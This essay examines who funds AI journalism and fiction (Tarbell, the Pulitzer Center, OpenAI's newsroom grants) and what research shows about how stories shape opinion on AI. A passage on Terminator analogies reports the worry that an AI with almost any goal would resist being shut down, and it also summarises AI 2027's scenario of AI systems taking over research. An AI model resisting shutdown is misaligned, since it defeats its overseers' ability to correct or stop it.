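The best-documented aftermath of a Tarbell-funded story is a dispute over Tarbell's own funding. In autumn 2025, the Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. One group in the story, FLI, is also a Tarbell donor. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

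OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said it was telling that the company was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing the findings. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy.

OpenAI was right that NBC should have disclosed the connection between Tarbell and FLI. FLI has given Tarbell $150,000, about 0.6% of Tarbell's known income, so Tarbell had little financial reason to want a story that flattered FLI. But readers couldn't judge that without knowing about the connection, and NBC told them only after OpenAI, the subject of the story, objected. Tani's account gives no sign that OpenAI disputed any fact in the story, so Crosson was right about the reporting.

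The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, made a broader accusation around the same time. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It concluded that a network of tech donors was paying to put reporters into major newsrooms, where they amplified the donors' concerns. Crosson replied that the fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy, and that Tarbell supported a wide range of perspectives.

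The review has two weaknesses. First, it has no comparison group. Reporters who cover AI write about safety and regulation whoever pays them, and the Examiner didn't count how often the fellows' colleagues at the same outlets did so. Second, many of the stories on its list are about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bias and the energy use of data centres. These are common public worries about AI, but donors who fear extinction tend to give most of them much lower priority. The Examiner also found some positive stories. The fellow at the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese company's researchers had become more efficient with AI. A few days later, the same fellow covered a study on how flattery by chatbots might harm mental health.

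One of the Examiner's other examples shows how hard influence is to detect. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left publication, for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth. The publication later ran several pieces critical of AI companies. These pieces would look the same whether the writers were pleasing a donor on a subject the grant didn't cover or simply believed what they wrote.

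Tani, Semafor's media editor, credits the fellows with newsworthy scoops, including some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But with trust in the media at a record low, Tani thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor had a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani also wrote to a leading thinker on media ethics, who couldn't comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

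### The Pulitzer Center

The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports reporting around the world, also pays for journalism about AI through fellowships. Its fellows keep working with their own outlets. The nine journalists who started in September 2026 report for publications in countries including Jordan, Colombia, Malawi, India and Indonesia. Each gets up to $25,000 for a ten-month investigation, along with training and mentors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. Together they can receive at most $225,000, slightly less than Tarbell gave one desk at NPR.

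The four earlier groups had 35 fellows, who reported from 29 countries. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network* describes their work on subjects including data centres' environmental effects, governments' use of AI in social welfare, and gig workers who unknowingly trained AI systems for repression. The centre also teaches reporters and editors to cover AI while avoiding "both hype and unnecessary alarmism".

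The Pulitzer Center also has a point of view. When it introduced its new fellows, it accused Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting stories about inevitability and extinction. Many of Tarbell's donors think extinction is the most important AI story. The Center also goes further than Tarbell in trying to bring about change, because it now requires every fellow to carry out an "impact plan" to get the findings to affected communities and policymakers. *AI Reporting Grants*, one of its calls for applications, lists the Open Society Foundations, Wellspring and Luminate among the AI programme's funders. A critic who objects to Tarbell because its donors have political aims should also object to this programme.

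### OpenAI's money for newsrooms

OpenAI has given American newsrooms about $25 million in cash over the last few years, not counting several large one-off gifts, according to Tofel (2026), *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*. This makes it the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. Richard Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. His figure is almost the same as the total Tarbell has received from all its donors.

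Most of OpenAI's money helps newsrooms use AI, whereas Tarbell's helps them report on it. One large recipient of OpenAI's money is the American Journalism Project, a philanthropy for local news. OpenAI first gave it $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in OpenAI software credits (OpenAI's *Partnership with American Journalism Project to support local news*). In July 2026, OpenAI promised another $5 million over two years, plus more credits (the American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support*). More than 50 news organisations can now get OpenAI's business products this way (OpenAI's *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms*).

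Another recipient is the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which started a programme with OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024. It has placed full-time AI engineers in 11 newsrooms for two years each. The engineer at The Philadelphia Inquirer built a chatbot that searches the newspaper's archive back to the 1970s, and two other newsrooms have adapted it. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI added $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits in September 2026, this time without Microsoft. Lenfest won't fund newsrooms that want AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing. OpenAI gets no direct access to the newsrooms' archives in return, unlike in its licensing deals with publishers, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024).

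The credits do help newsrooms. The Inquirer recently used them to process more than 270,000 archive photographs, which would otherwise have cost it around $13,500, or about 5 cents each. The credits also get newsrooms used to OpenAI's products, and Tofel assumes that the company regards the whole effort partly as marketing.

OpenAI is directly funding four local newsrooms at Axios for three years, starting with three reporters in Pittsburgh. Axios hasn't disclosed the amount. Its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, said that nothing Axios does depends on OpenAI (Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025)). In Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI*, he describes the deal as an ordinary sale, which you accept if the price seems fair. But Axios also covers OpenAI, so it may have to investigate its own customer, which newsrooms don't normally have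 to do.

Tofel doesn't think newsrooms should refuse the money, but he worries that they will come to rely on it and then lose it, as happened with Facebook's and Google's support. OpenAI is also opposing them in court, defending its right to train on their articles without paying. And the more a company gives, he writes, the more tempted newsrooms will be to avoid criticizing it. He therefore wants every newsroom that takes the money to put a matching effort into holding AI companies to account. His warning is more believable because he has been a consultant to both the American Journalism Project and Lenfest, which distribute the money.

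The only inside account comes from Ben Werdmuller, who hired two of the Lenfest fellows while a technology director at ProPublica and never felt any need to depart from the newsroom's very careful approach to AI (Werdmuller, 2026, *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*). This is reassuring, but Werdmuller ran technology, and an editor choosing which investigation to pursue would be more likely to face pressure to go easy on OpenAI. Neither Werdmuller nor Tofel describes a story that OpenAI's money prevented.

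### Disclosure, editorial control and anonymous gifts

Paying for coverage of a subject is normal in non-profit journalism. The Institute for Nonprofit News's standards allow a newsroom to take donations for particular topics, but not to give donors any right to review or influence the stories. AJI has adopted these standards for its news site NOTUS. The news agency AP also takes money from foundations, after checking each one's commitment to editorial independence, and says its control over its journalism is non-negotiable.

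Tarbell's rules are similar. Crosson describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and newsrooms. If both hold, a donor who disliked a fellow's story could complain to Tarbell, but Tarbell would have no power over the story. The donor could still stop giving. Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through Platformer, and that Tarbell hadn't interfered in editorial decisions.

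Tarbell names everyone who gives more than $10,000 and accepts no anonymous donations above that amount. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* has a lower threshold of $5,000 a year, but it is less strict about large gifts because it allows exceptions as long as anonymous gifts stay below 15% of annual revenue. An organisation with $10 million a year could take almost $1.5 million from donors it doesn't name on its website.

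Disclosure to readers is the weakest safeguard. Tarbell asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support, but each newsroom controls what it publishes, as NBC's late addition of a disclosure shows. The Tarbell Center's name also means little to most people. It is funded by Coefficient Giving, which is funded by Dustin Moskovitz, one of the first investors in Anthropic. A reader of a story critical of OpenAI might want to know that the reporter's salary came largely from a shareholder in OpenAI's main rival. Tofel advises newsrooms that use OpenAI's money to name OpenAI as well as the intermediary, and the same advice to name the original funder would suit Tarbell's partners.

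Transformer has a simpler task because it publishes its own work. According to its *Editorial standards and ethics*, it discloses the relationship whenever it reports on its funders or interviews someone who works for them, and it takes no advertising or sponsorship.

### The choice of topics

All these safeguards apply after somebody has decided what to pay for. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an attack on Tarbell in a partisan newsletter, argues that an organisation that picks which pitches get money is already exercising editorial power, before anyone has published a word. The newsletter is hostile to everything Tarbell does, but on this point it's right, and the same is true of any other funder of reporting. The Pulitzer Center and Tarbell ask for noticeably different stories:

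| Funder | Topics in its calls for applications |
|---|---|
| Tarbell, institutional grants | Accountability of frontier AI companies; lobbying and campaign finance; policy in the US, UK and EU; AI incidents; explainers; AI's transformative potential; China; jobs |
| Pulitzer Center, AI reporting grants | AI supply chains; governments' purchases of algorithmic and surveillance systems; environmental impact; disinformation; warfare; transparency and governance |

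Tarbell's list concentrates on the companies that build the most powerful systems, and the Pulitzer Center's on the people those systems affect, especially in poorer countries. Both lists are reasonable, but each funder can get more of the coverage it thinks is missing without changing a sentence in anyone's article. A randomised experiment with American news outlets found that the topics outlets choose affect what the public discusses.

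Tarbell's list includes AI's transformative potential as well as incidents, so it isn't one-sided. Tarbell's interest in political money is narrower. Abu-Fadel describes it as covering how AI companies and allied groups influence American politics, but AI safety organisations also lobby and buy advertising. A Tarbell-funded investigation of Coefficient Giving would be good evidence of independence, as would a tough series on OpenAI from one of the newsrooms where OpenAI pays for the engineer.

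When the money comes from a company, the bigger danger is that some stories never appear. An editor who drops an idea about OpenAI doesn't need to tell anyone why, and may not be sure of the reason. Disclosure can't help, because there is no article to attach it to. A researcher could compare coverage of OpenAI before and after the first payment, in newsrooms with and without its support, but would need to account for the newsrooms that apply probably being friendlier to AI already.

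Tofel worries less about gifts from people who have become rich through AI, because there will be many such donors and they will want different things. Tarbell, however, still depends on one philanthropy. If Anthropic's employees start giving to Tarbell too, many of its new donors will own shares in a company that its fellows cover.

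## Fiction, film and art

Funders of a film or novel about AI can have far more say over its message than funders of reporting, because the writer makes up the events. Supporters of such funding can also cite some famous successes. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched a thriller about a teenage hacker, asked his top general whether it could happen, and 15 months later signed a directive on computer security. Few viewers have that kind of power, though, and experiments and surveys find that stories have less dramatic effects on everyone else.

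### How stories persuade

People tend to argue back when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them, and they often avoid messages they expect to disagree with. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, give two reasons why a story might overcome this resistance. People choose to watch entertainment, so they may sit through a message they would have skipped in a lecture. Viewers absorbed in a plot also think of fewer objections because they are busy following it.

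Stories may also influence people's judgments through memory. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, and a film can provide a vivid example of something that has never happened. *Learning From Fiction* (2009) draws on psychology to argue that fiction can affect which new technologies people expect and how they weigh the risks. This is likely to apply to AI, since no one has encountered a superintelligence outside fiction. But an unrealistic example may come to mind as easily as a realistic one.

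Rahmani and colleagues combined 77 experiments on films, television, radio dramas and podcasts, with 24,380 participants. Most compared people who got a story with people who got no message or an unrelated one. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| What the researchers compared | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
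| Story against no message, all outcomes | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Beliefs only | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Attitudes only | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Behaviour only | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Priorities only | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| Laboratory experiments only | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| Field experiments only | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |
| Story against a non-narrative message with the same content | 0.23 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

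An effect of 0.24 would move a person from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 59th percentile, which is respectable for one film. The field experiments are closest to what a funder would be paying for, but their average effect is a third of the laboratory one and could be zero. The "priorities" row, which covers salience, rests on four experiments. So there is decent evidence that stories change what people think about an issue, but hardly any on whether they make people care about it more than about other issues.

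Older reviews differ on the size of the effect. Braddock and Dillard's *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* found a correlation of 0.19 between exposure to a story and attitudes that fit it, equivalent to about 0.39 standard deviations. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* found a correlation of 0.063 across 25 studies, or about 0.13 standard deviations.

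The last row of the table matters most to a funder choosing between a film and an explainer. Stories did somewhat better than plain messages on average, but with only 14 comparisons the difference could be chance. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another review, suggests that the choice depends on the goal, because statistics did more to change beliefs and attitudes while stories did more to change what people intended to do.

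Rahmani and colleagues think stories may help mainly by attracting bigger and more varied audiences. This is plausible because participants in several experiments enjoyed the story more than the plain version. However, no experiment comparing the two formats let people choose whether to watch.

Films that studios made purely to entertain had nearly the same average effect as stories designed to persuade. The two groups of experiments covered different topics, so the comparison is rough. Still, it gives funders a reason to consider advising the writers of a popular series before paying for a new film.

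### What people think AI is

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of 1,078 people in the UK about four hopes and four fears that recur in English-language stories about AI. They described each one in a sentence and asked people whether they had come across it in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and whether they thought it would come true.

| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
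|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| AI replaces people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| AI strengthens our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| People prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
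| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| AI enhancements make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Only two of the eight ideas excited more people than they worried. Even before chatbots were popular, 44% had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, and 30% thought it likely. Most of the audience for a film about this today will therefore already know the idea, although computers becoming more powerful than people is much less extreme than human extinction.

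It is harder to say whether people got these ideas from fiction. Of the 622 respondents who described AI in their own words, 25% mentioned robots, which Cave and colleagues partly attribute to films. But only 14 people mentioned fiction. The film named most often was *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, with six mentions, while *The Terminator* had two.

Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter looked for a direct effect of science fiction on opinions about autonomous weapons, in an experiment they described in Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans about the weapons and about which science fiction films and series they had seen. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference to people's opposition. Half of the sample answered the film questions first, which should have made them think of killer robots, but this made no significant difference either. People who had seen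 a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others, especially if the film questions came first.

The result for heavy viewers is only a correlation, and people who watch a lot of science fiction differ from other people in many ways. Surveys about other technologies and about AI in general have often found these viewers more enthusiastic than average. A frightening film can also make a technology look exciting. Funders face a version of Karnofsky's worry here, that warnings may mainly teach people how powerful AI will be.

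### Killer robots

One complaint about pictures of killer robots comes from people concerned with the AI in use now. Better Images of AI (2023), a project that offers alternatives to the usual stock pictures, warns in its guide that stock images strongly influence how non-experts understand a subject and that many images of AI are misleading. In a statement carried in the Social Science Research Council's *Better Images of AI* (2023), the project objects that pictures of sentient robots hide the humans accountable for a system and suggest that robots are involved when they aren't. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) gives examples from coverage of military AI, in which angry metal humanoids carry guns or press nuclear buttons. Cave and colleagues fear that someone who imagines AI this way will overlook problems like algorithmic bias.

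The other complaint comes from people who worry about extinction and think the comparison with films makes them look silly. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that films about robots with a deep loathing for humanity had damaged work on AI risk. Yudkowsky has complained about journalists who illustrate every article on the subject with the Terminator.

In 2022, the pseudonymous forum writer skluug argued against telling people that the danger from AI is nothing like *The Terminator*. In the film, the military AI Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, not because it hates them, and in the sequel it fights back when they try to switch it off. AI safety researchers have a similar worry, that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from shutting it down. skluug thinks that denying the similarity is dishonest and also unwise, because a listener who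 then hears about machines exterminating humanity will wonder what the difference is.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias agrees in *The case for Terminator analogies*, but points out that most people remember the films as being about a time-travelling android who gets into fights. This makes the comparison less useful, since someone who has to explain the backstory first could explain the actual risk in the same time. The comparison may also put off engineers and officials more than it attracts anyone else.

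skluug's reply doesn't answer the complaint about stock images. Even if Skynet is a fair picture of a future danger, a metal skull is a misleading illustration for an article about software that assesses benefit claims. How much harm such pictures do is unclear, however. Young and Carpenter's experiment tested a label and a set of questions about films, not photographs. Carpenter has also found that "killer robots" does affect how the media cover the campaign against these weapons, even though it doesn't seem to frighten the public.

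The Future of Life Institute used the fear of autonomous weapons in *Slaughterbots*, a short film from November 2017 in which terrorists massacre people with small drones. It came out during United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons, and within about a month it had more than 2 million views and dozens of news stories. Paul Scharre, an expert on military technology, wrote in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that it "works great" as propaganda but fails as an argument for a ban. In a passage quoted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), the film's defenders replied that they and many other experts still found it plausible that such weapons could kill on a massive scale. They also said that Scharre's doubts about a ban didn't fit the historical record. The meetings ended inconclusively, and neither side had evidence of how the film affected viewers' opinions.

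### *WarGames*, *The Day After* and *The Day After Tomorrow*

In *WarGames*, a boy breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched the film at Camp David the weekend it came out, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" According to Kaplan (2016), Vessey looked into it and returned a week later with his answer: "The problem is much worse than you think." After several government studies, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified policy on the security of telecommunications and computer systems.

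This anecdote is very good because the question, the answer and the directive follow one another so closely, but it is evidence about only one viewer. Vessey needed only a week to find out how bad the problem was, so somebody in the government must have known already, and the film brought it to the president's attention. The president might have heard about it soon anyway, because that same summer the FBI was investigating young hackers from Milwaukee who had got into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

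*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had a much bigger audience, and there is some research on it. It cost ABC $7 million (Craig 2023, *The Day After*). About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983, so it cost roughly 7 cents per viewer. Campaigners for a nuclear weapons freeze organised viewing parties, and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared the film would turn the public against Reagan's policies.

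Both groups overestimated the film's effect. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, concludes that the film had little impact on public opinion about a freeze, though it drew many people into the debate. One reason may be that support was already high, with as many as eight in ten people in favor of a freeze in some 1982 polls.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient, and more people intended to do something to prevent it, especially among those who had watched. But people also felt less able to make a difference, and they had less hope of surviving a nuclear war and less desire to survive one.

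Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the huge public controversy around it. If they are right, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate a famous film's effect. But the news may also have frightened people, as Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, and a survey of this kind can't separate the effect of the news from that of the film.

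Claims about the film's effect on leaders go much further. Lowry, in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, writes that the film "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War". Craig also links it to Reagan's turn towards arms control. Both start from the fact that Reagan saw the film early. He wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", but *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, from Mental Floss, quotes more of the entry. Reagan concluded that America had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war, which were both already aims of his policy.

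Reagan had other reasons to be frightened that autumn. In September the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, and in early November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a first strike. The film may have made those events feel more real to him, but nobody can tell how much of his change of course it caused.

In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz found that people who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change sets off a sudden ice age, were more worried about climate change than people who hadn't. Some of them had probably gone to see it because they were already worried. Only about a tenth of American adults saw it in cinemas, too few to shift national opinion. In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned people before and after they watched the film. Viewers became more concerned and more willing to act, but they thought climate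 change was less likely to cause extreme events than they had before watching. The film's far-fetched plot may have made real forecasts seem far-fetched too.

The philosopher Toby Ord offers a more hopeful example, which skluug quotes. The asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out around the time that American politicians of both parties began to support a search for dangerous asteroids. But Ord gives part of the credit for that support to a comet seen hitting Jupiter a few years earlier.

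Studios and a television network paid for all of these films because they expected people to watch them. These examples show that a film can reach a president or 100 million people, but they provide little evidence of what a donor could achieve by funding one. Unlike *WarGames*, a great many thrillers never got a president's attention.

### Letters from the future

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful tests of whether an emotional story leads to action. In the study, 1,654 American parents read two scenarios for the climate in 2050, one in which society acts and one in which it doesn't. One group read them as a dry policy document, another as an AI-written letter in the voice of a stranger living in 2050, and a third as an AI-written letter in the voice of their own child, personalized with the child's name, age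 and location.

Both letters increased parents' empathy for people living in 2050 by about 0.6 points. But support for a package of climate policies was almost identical in the three groups, differing by no more than 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The parents also got a 50-cent bonus that they could give to a tree-planting charity. Those who had read a letter were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to donate. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the data don't rule out an increase of as much as 9 or 10 points. The letter from the reader's own child did no better than the one from a stranger.

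The experiment showed that the letters did no better than a factual report, which fits the lack of a proven advantage for stories in Rahmani and colleagues' review. It didn't show that the letters had no effect.

The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs confirming. But *The Day After* also left people feeling less able to do anything about the danger. Stories about AI could easily have the same effect, because 62% of the people in Cave and colleagues' survey already felt unable to influence how AI develops.

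The researchers analysed only the parents who had opened both scenarios, which weakens the experiment. They had announced this plan beforehand, but it excluded almost a third of the 2,422 valid participants, and many more from the letter groups than from the report group. If the three groups started equal in size, about 82% of the parents given the report opened both scenarios, compared with 64% for the stranger's letter and 59% for the child's. The parents who kept reading the letters were probably keener than average, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were.

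*The As-If Machine* (2026) had more success with personalised what-if stories, also written with the help of AI. They moved attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations compared with a standard story and 0.67 compared with a placebo. For science funding, the effects were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the smaller one wasn't statistically significant, probably because people already had firmer views on the subject. By that logic, stories about AI would have worked best before most people had an opinion on it. Opinions may have been hardening since attention surged in September 2026.

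### *Writing Doom*, *AI 2027* and *The AI Doc*

The best-known film to come out of AI safety funding is probably *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short by Suzy Shepherd about television writers who have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season. It won the $20,000 grand prize in the Future of Life Institute's 2024 contest for creative work and had 507,000 views on YouTube about a year later. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total viewing time was 4.6 million minutes.

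Dividing those minutes by the prize gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, but the prize is not what the film cost. One creator guessed that Shepherd had spent less than $20,000 in cash, not counting her own time. If the full cost at market wages were, say, $100,000, the result would be 46 minutes per dollar, which is still well above the 8 that a Super Bowl advertisement gets but no longer exceptional. The prize may also be a good deal for a funder because entrants pay for their own films, including the ones that lose.

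*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by a small group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It follows a fictional AI company month by month as its systems take over its research, and in one of its two endings humanity goes extinct. The forecasters intended it as a prediction, but most people seem to have read it as a story, which led to a video adaptation with almost 9 million views.

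Vice-President JD Vance said in an interview with The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the scenario's worse ending, a race with China leads to extinction. A story can reach an influential policymaker, but that reader may come away more worried about a rival country than about AI.

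The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and opened in cinemas two months later. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asks people who expect catastrophe, people who expect a golden age and the heads of AI companies what sort of world his child will live in. Because it includes so many viewpoints, the film meets Coefficient Giving's standard of thoughtful discussion better than most fiction could.

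A funder could have tested whether *The AI Doc* changed anyone's mind by offering free tickets to a random half of a few thousand volunteers, then asking all of them a month later how worried they were about AI and how they ranked it against other issues. Ticket sales and reviews wouldn't show this. The experiment would cost very little compared with a cinema release, and it would work equally well for MIRI's film.

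### Novels and visual art

AI safety donors have spent almost nothing on novels or visual art. No novelist or visual artist is among the named recipients of the $32 million in known communication grants. The Future of Life Institute's contest offered $70,000 in prizes for creative work of all kinds, about 0.2% of that sum. Money for the Better Images of AI guide came from other funders, mainly a British research council for the arts and humanities.

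Evidence about written stories is mixed. In the review of health communication, audio and video stories had a significant effect but printed ones didn't, whereas Braddock and Dillard found that the medium made no difference. Rahmani and colleagues excluded printed stories. A novel that someone chooses and reads for ten hours also has little in common with a short text in an experiment.

Pictures would be easier to test. A researcher could show people the same article about AI with a picture of a metal skull, one of Better Images of AI's alternatives, or no picture, then ask what the article was about and who was responsible for the system. An online experiment like this might cost a few thousand dollars and would help settle whether newspapers should stop using the skull.

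## Counter-narratives to AI hype and the paid campaigns on each side

There is far more money in exaggerating what AI can do than in exaggerating how menacing it looks, as pictures of metal skulls do. Many people who want more spending on communication therefore want a counter-narrative, a public account to displace the AI industry's dominant account of its own products. They disagree about what it should contain. Some accept that AI is powerful but dispute that it is safe or under control. Others dispute that it is as powerful as the industry claims, and some of them think talk of extinction is also hype.

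### How hype works

A company that persuades people its technology will change everything can sell its shares for more, sign up customers who fear being left behind and hire researchers who want to take part. Its existing investors also profit, so they have a reason to repeat the claim. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) notes that AI chief executives predict a century of progress in the next few years. Someone with shares to sell has a motive to say this whether or not it's true, which is a good reason to check the claim but doesn't show that it's false.

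Media companies gain from dramatic stories because they attract readers. Reporters also depend on AI companies for much of their information. When a company announces a model that nobody else can use yet, it has usually chosen the tests, run them and written up the results, so even a sceptical reporter has to start from the company's figures. Creators who warn about AI have the same incentive as media companies to exaggerate, as Drew Spartz's "murder" title showed.

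Some exaggeration is unintentional. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". The verb presents the program as a speaker, and readers tend to assume that speakers have beliefs and understand what they are saying. Fluent text has a similar effect, even on people who know that a computer produced it. Freire and colleagues call this linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and they think experts are prone to it too. They recommend describing the specific capacities a system has demonstrated. A reporter who took this advice would write that a program had found nine of the ten errors planted in a contract, not that it understood contract law. Their article is a review that gives reasons to expect this kind of exaggeration but does not estimate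 how much of it there is.

The linguist Emily Bender thinks the hype starts with the name "artificial intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, though people use it as if it did. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, so it has been used to raise money from the beginning.

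The claim that powerful AI is inevitable has the most direct effect on policy. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and proposed using that name for the most advanced AI. If superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, the only open question is who builds it first, and a country that regulates its companies seems to be choosing to lose. Officials who believe this hold back from regulating, so the companies build faster and the prediction starts to look correct.

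American voters don't seem to have accepted this reasoning. In November 2026 they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). People can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having any view about superintelligence, but few would bother to vote against something they thought nobody could stop.

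### The danger narrative

MIRI, ControlAI and FLI broadly agree with the companies that AI will be extremely powerful, and argue that this is why it is dangerous. The great advantage of this danger narrative is that its proponents can use the industry's own evidence. They don't have to convince people who use AI at work every day that it hardly works, and when the warning comes from an insider, a company can't easily dismiss it as ignorance. According to Sinha, the surge of attention in September 2026 had two triggers, a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

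The narrative also directly counters claims that AI development is inevitable. If the people building a technology fear it, that is a reason to ask whether they should continue.

Sinha objects that safety concerns "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that month, and that this has happened at least once a year since FLI's open letter of 2023. In Sinha's view, panic about rogue machine minds and utopian hype rest on the same broken metaphors, and both derail law and policy. Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns is an empirical question, which some experiments have tested. But Sinha is surely right that the panic and the hype share an assumption, and Trump's speech shows how easily a politician can repeat the warning's claims about AI's power and leave out the danger.

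In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi trace this assumption and today's debates to 1990s science fiction. They point especially to the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea of a sudden "Singularity" after which machines either eliminate humanity or make people into gods, and they call it a scandal that this dream still shapes debate. The history is useful, but an idea can come from fiction and still be right, as Reagan learned about the computer break-in in *WarGames*.

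The most common objection to warnings about extinction is that they advertise AI by making it sound capable. That doesn't explain why much of the industry fights them. Its political donors pay to oppose the rules that the warnings are meant to produce, and a network of influencers who were probably paid for pro-industry posts has attacked "AI doomers". Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge of The Intercept that he thinks the companies underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for", which might take their jobs or even kill them.

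A company's warning about AI can probably raise its value with investors while lowering its standing with voters. Anthropic's motives are the hardest to judge, because it sells AI, warns about it and pays for campaigns to regulate it. Its behaviour so far is consistent with sincere concern, with marketing and with an attempt to get rules that suit the company.

### The sceptical narrative

Sceptics would rather not concede the companies' premise. If Bender is right about the term "AI", the claim that "AI will transform education" means little until someone specifies which system will do what, and for whom. Asking for these specifics is a practical way to resist hype, because people who aren't engineers can rely on their own judgement. A school board can ask what a product costs and whether it has helped any pupils without having a view on superintelligence. The sceptical narrative also keeps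 attention on the people who build, buy and profit from a system, who can be overlooked when everyone is discussing what the machine wants.

The weakness of dismissing AI as hype is that people who expect a technology to disappoint have little reason to prepare for its success. A union that thinks AI can't do its members' jobs, for example, will not bargain over what happens when it can. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI, leaving debate about its threats and opportunities to the right. The article quotes Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, who predicts that the left will come to see this as "a generational mistake". Achiam works for a company that benefits when people take AI seriously, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

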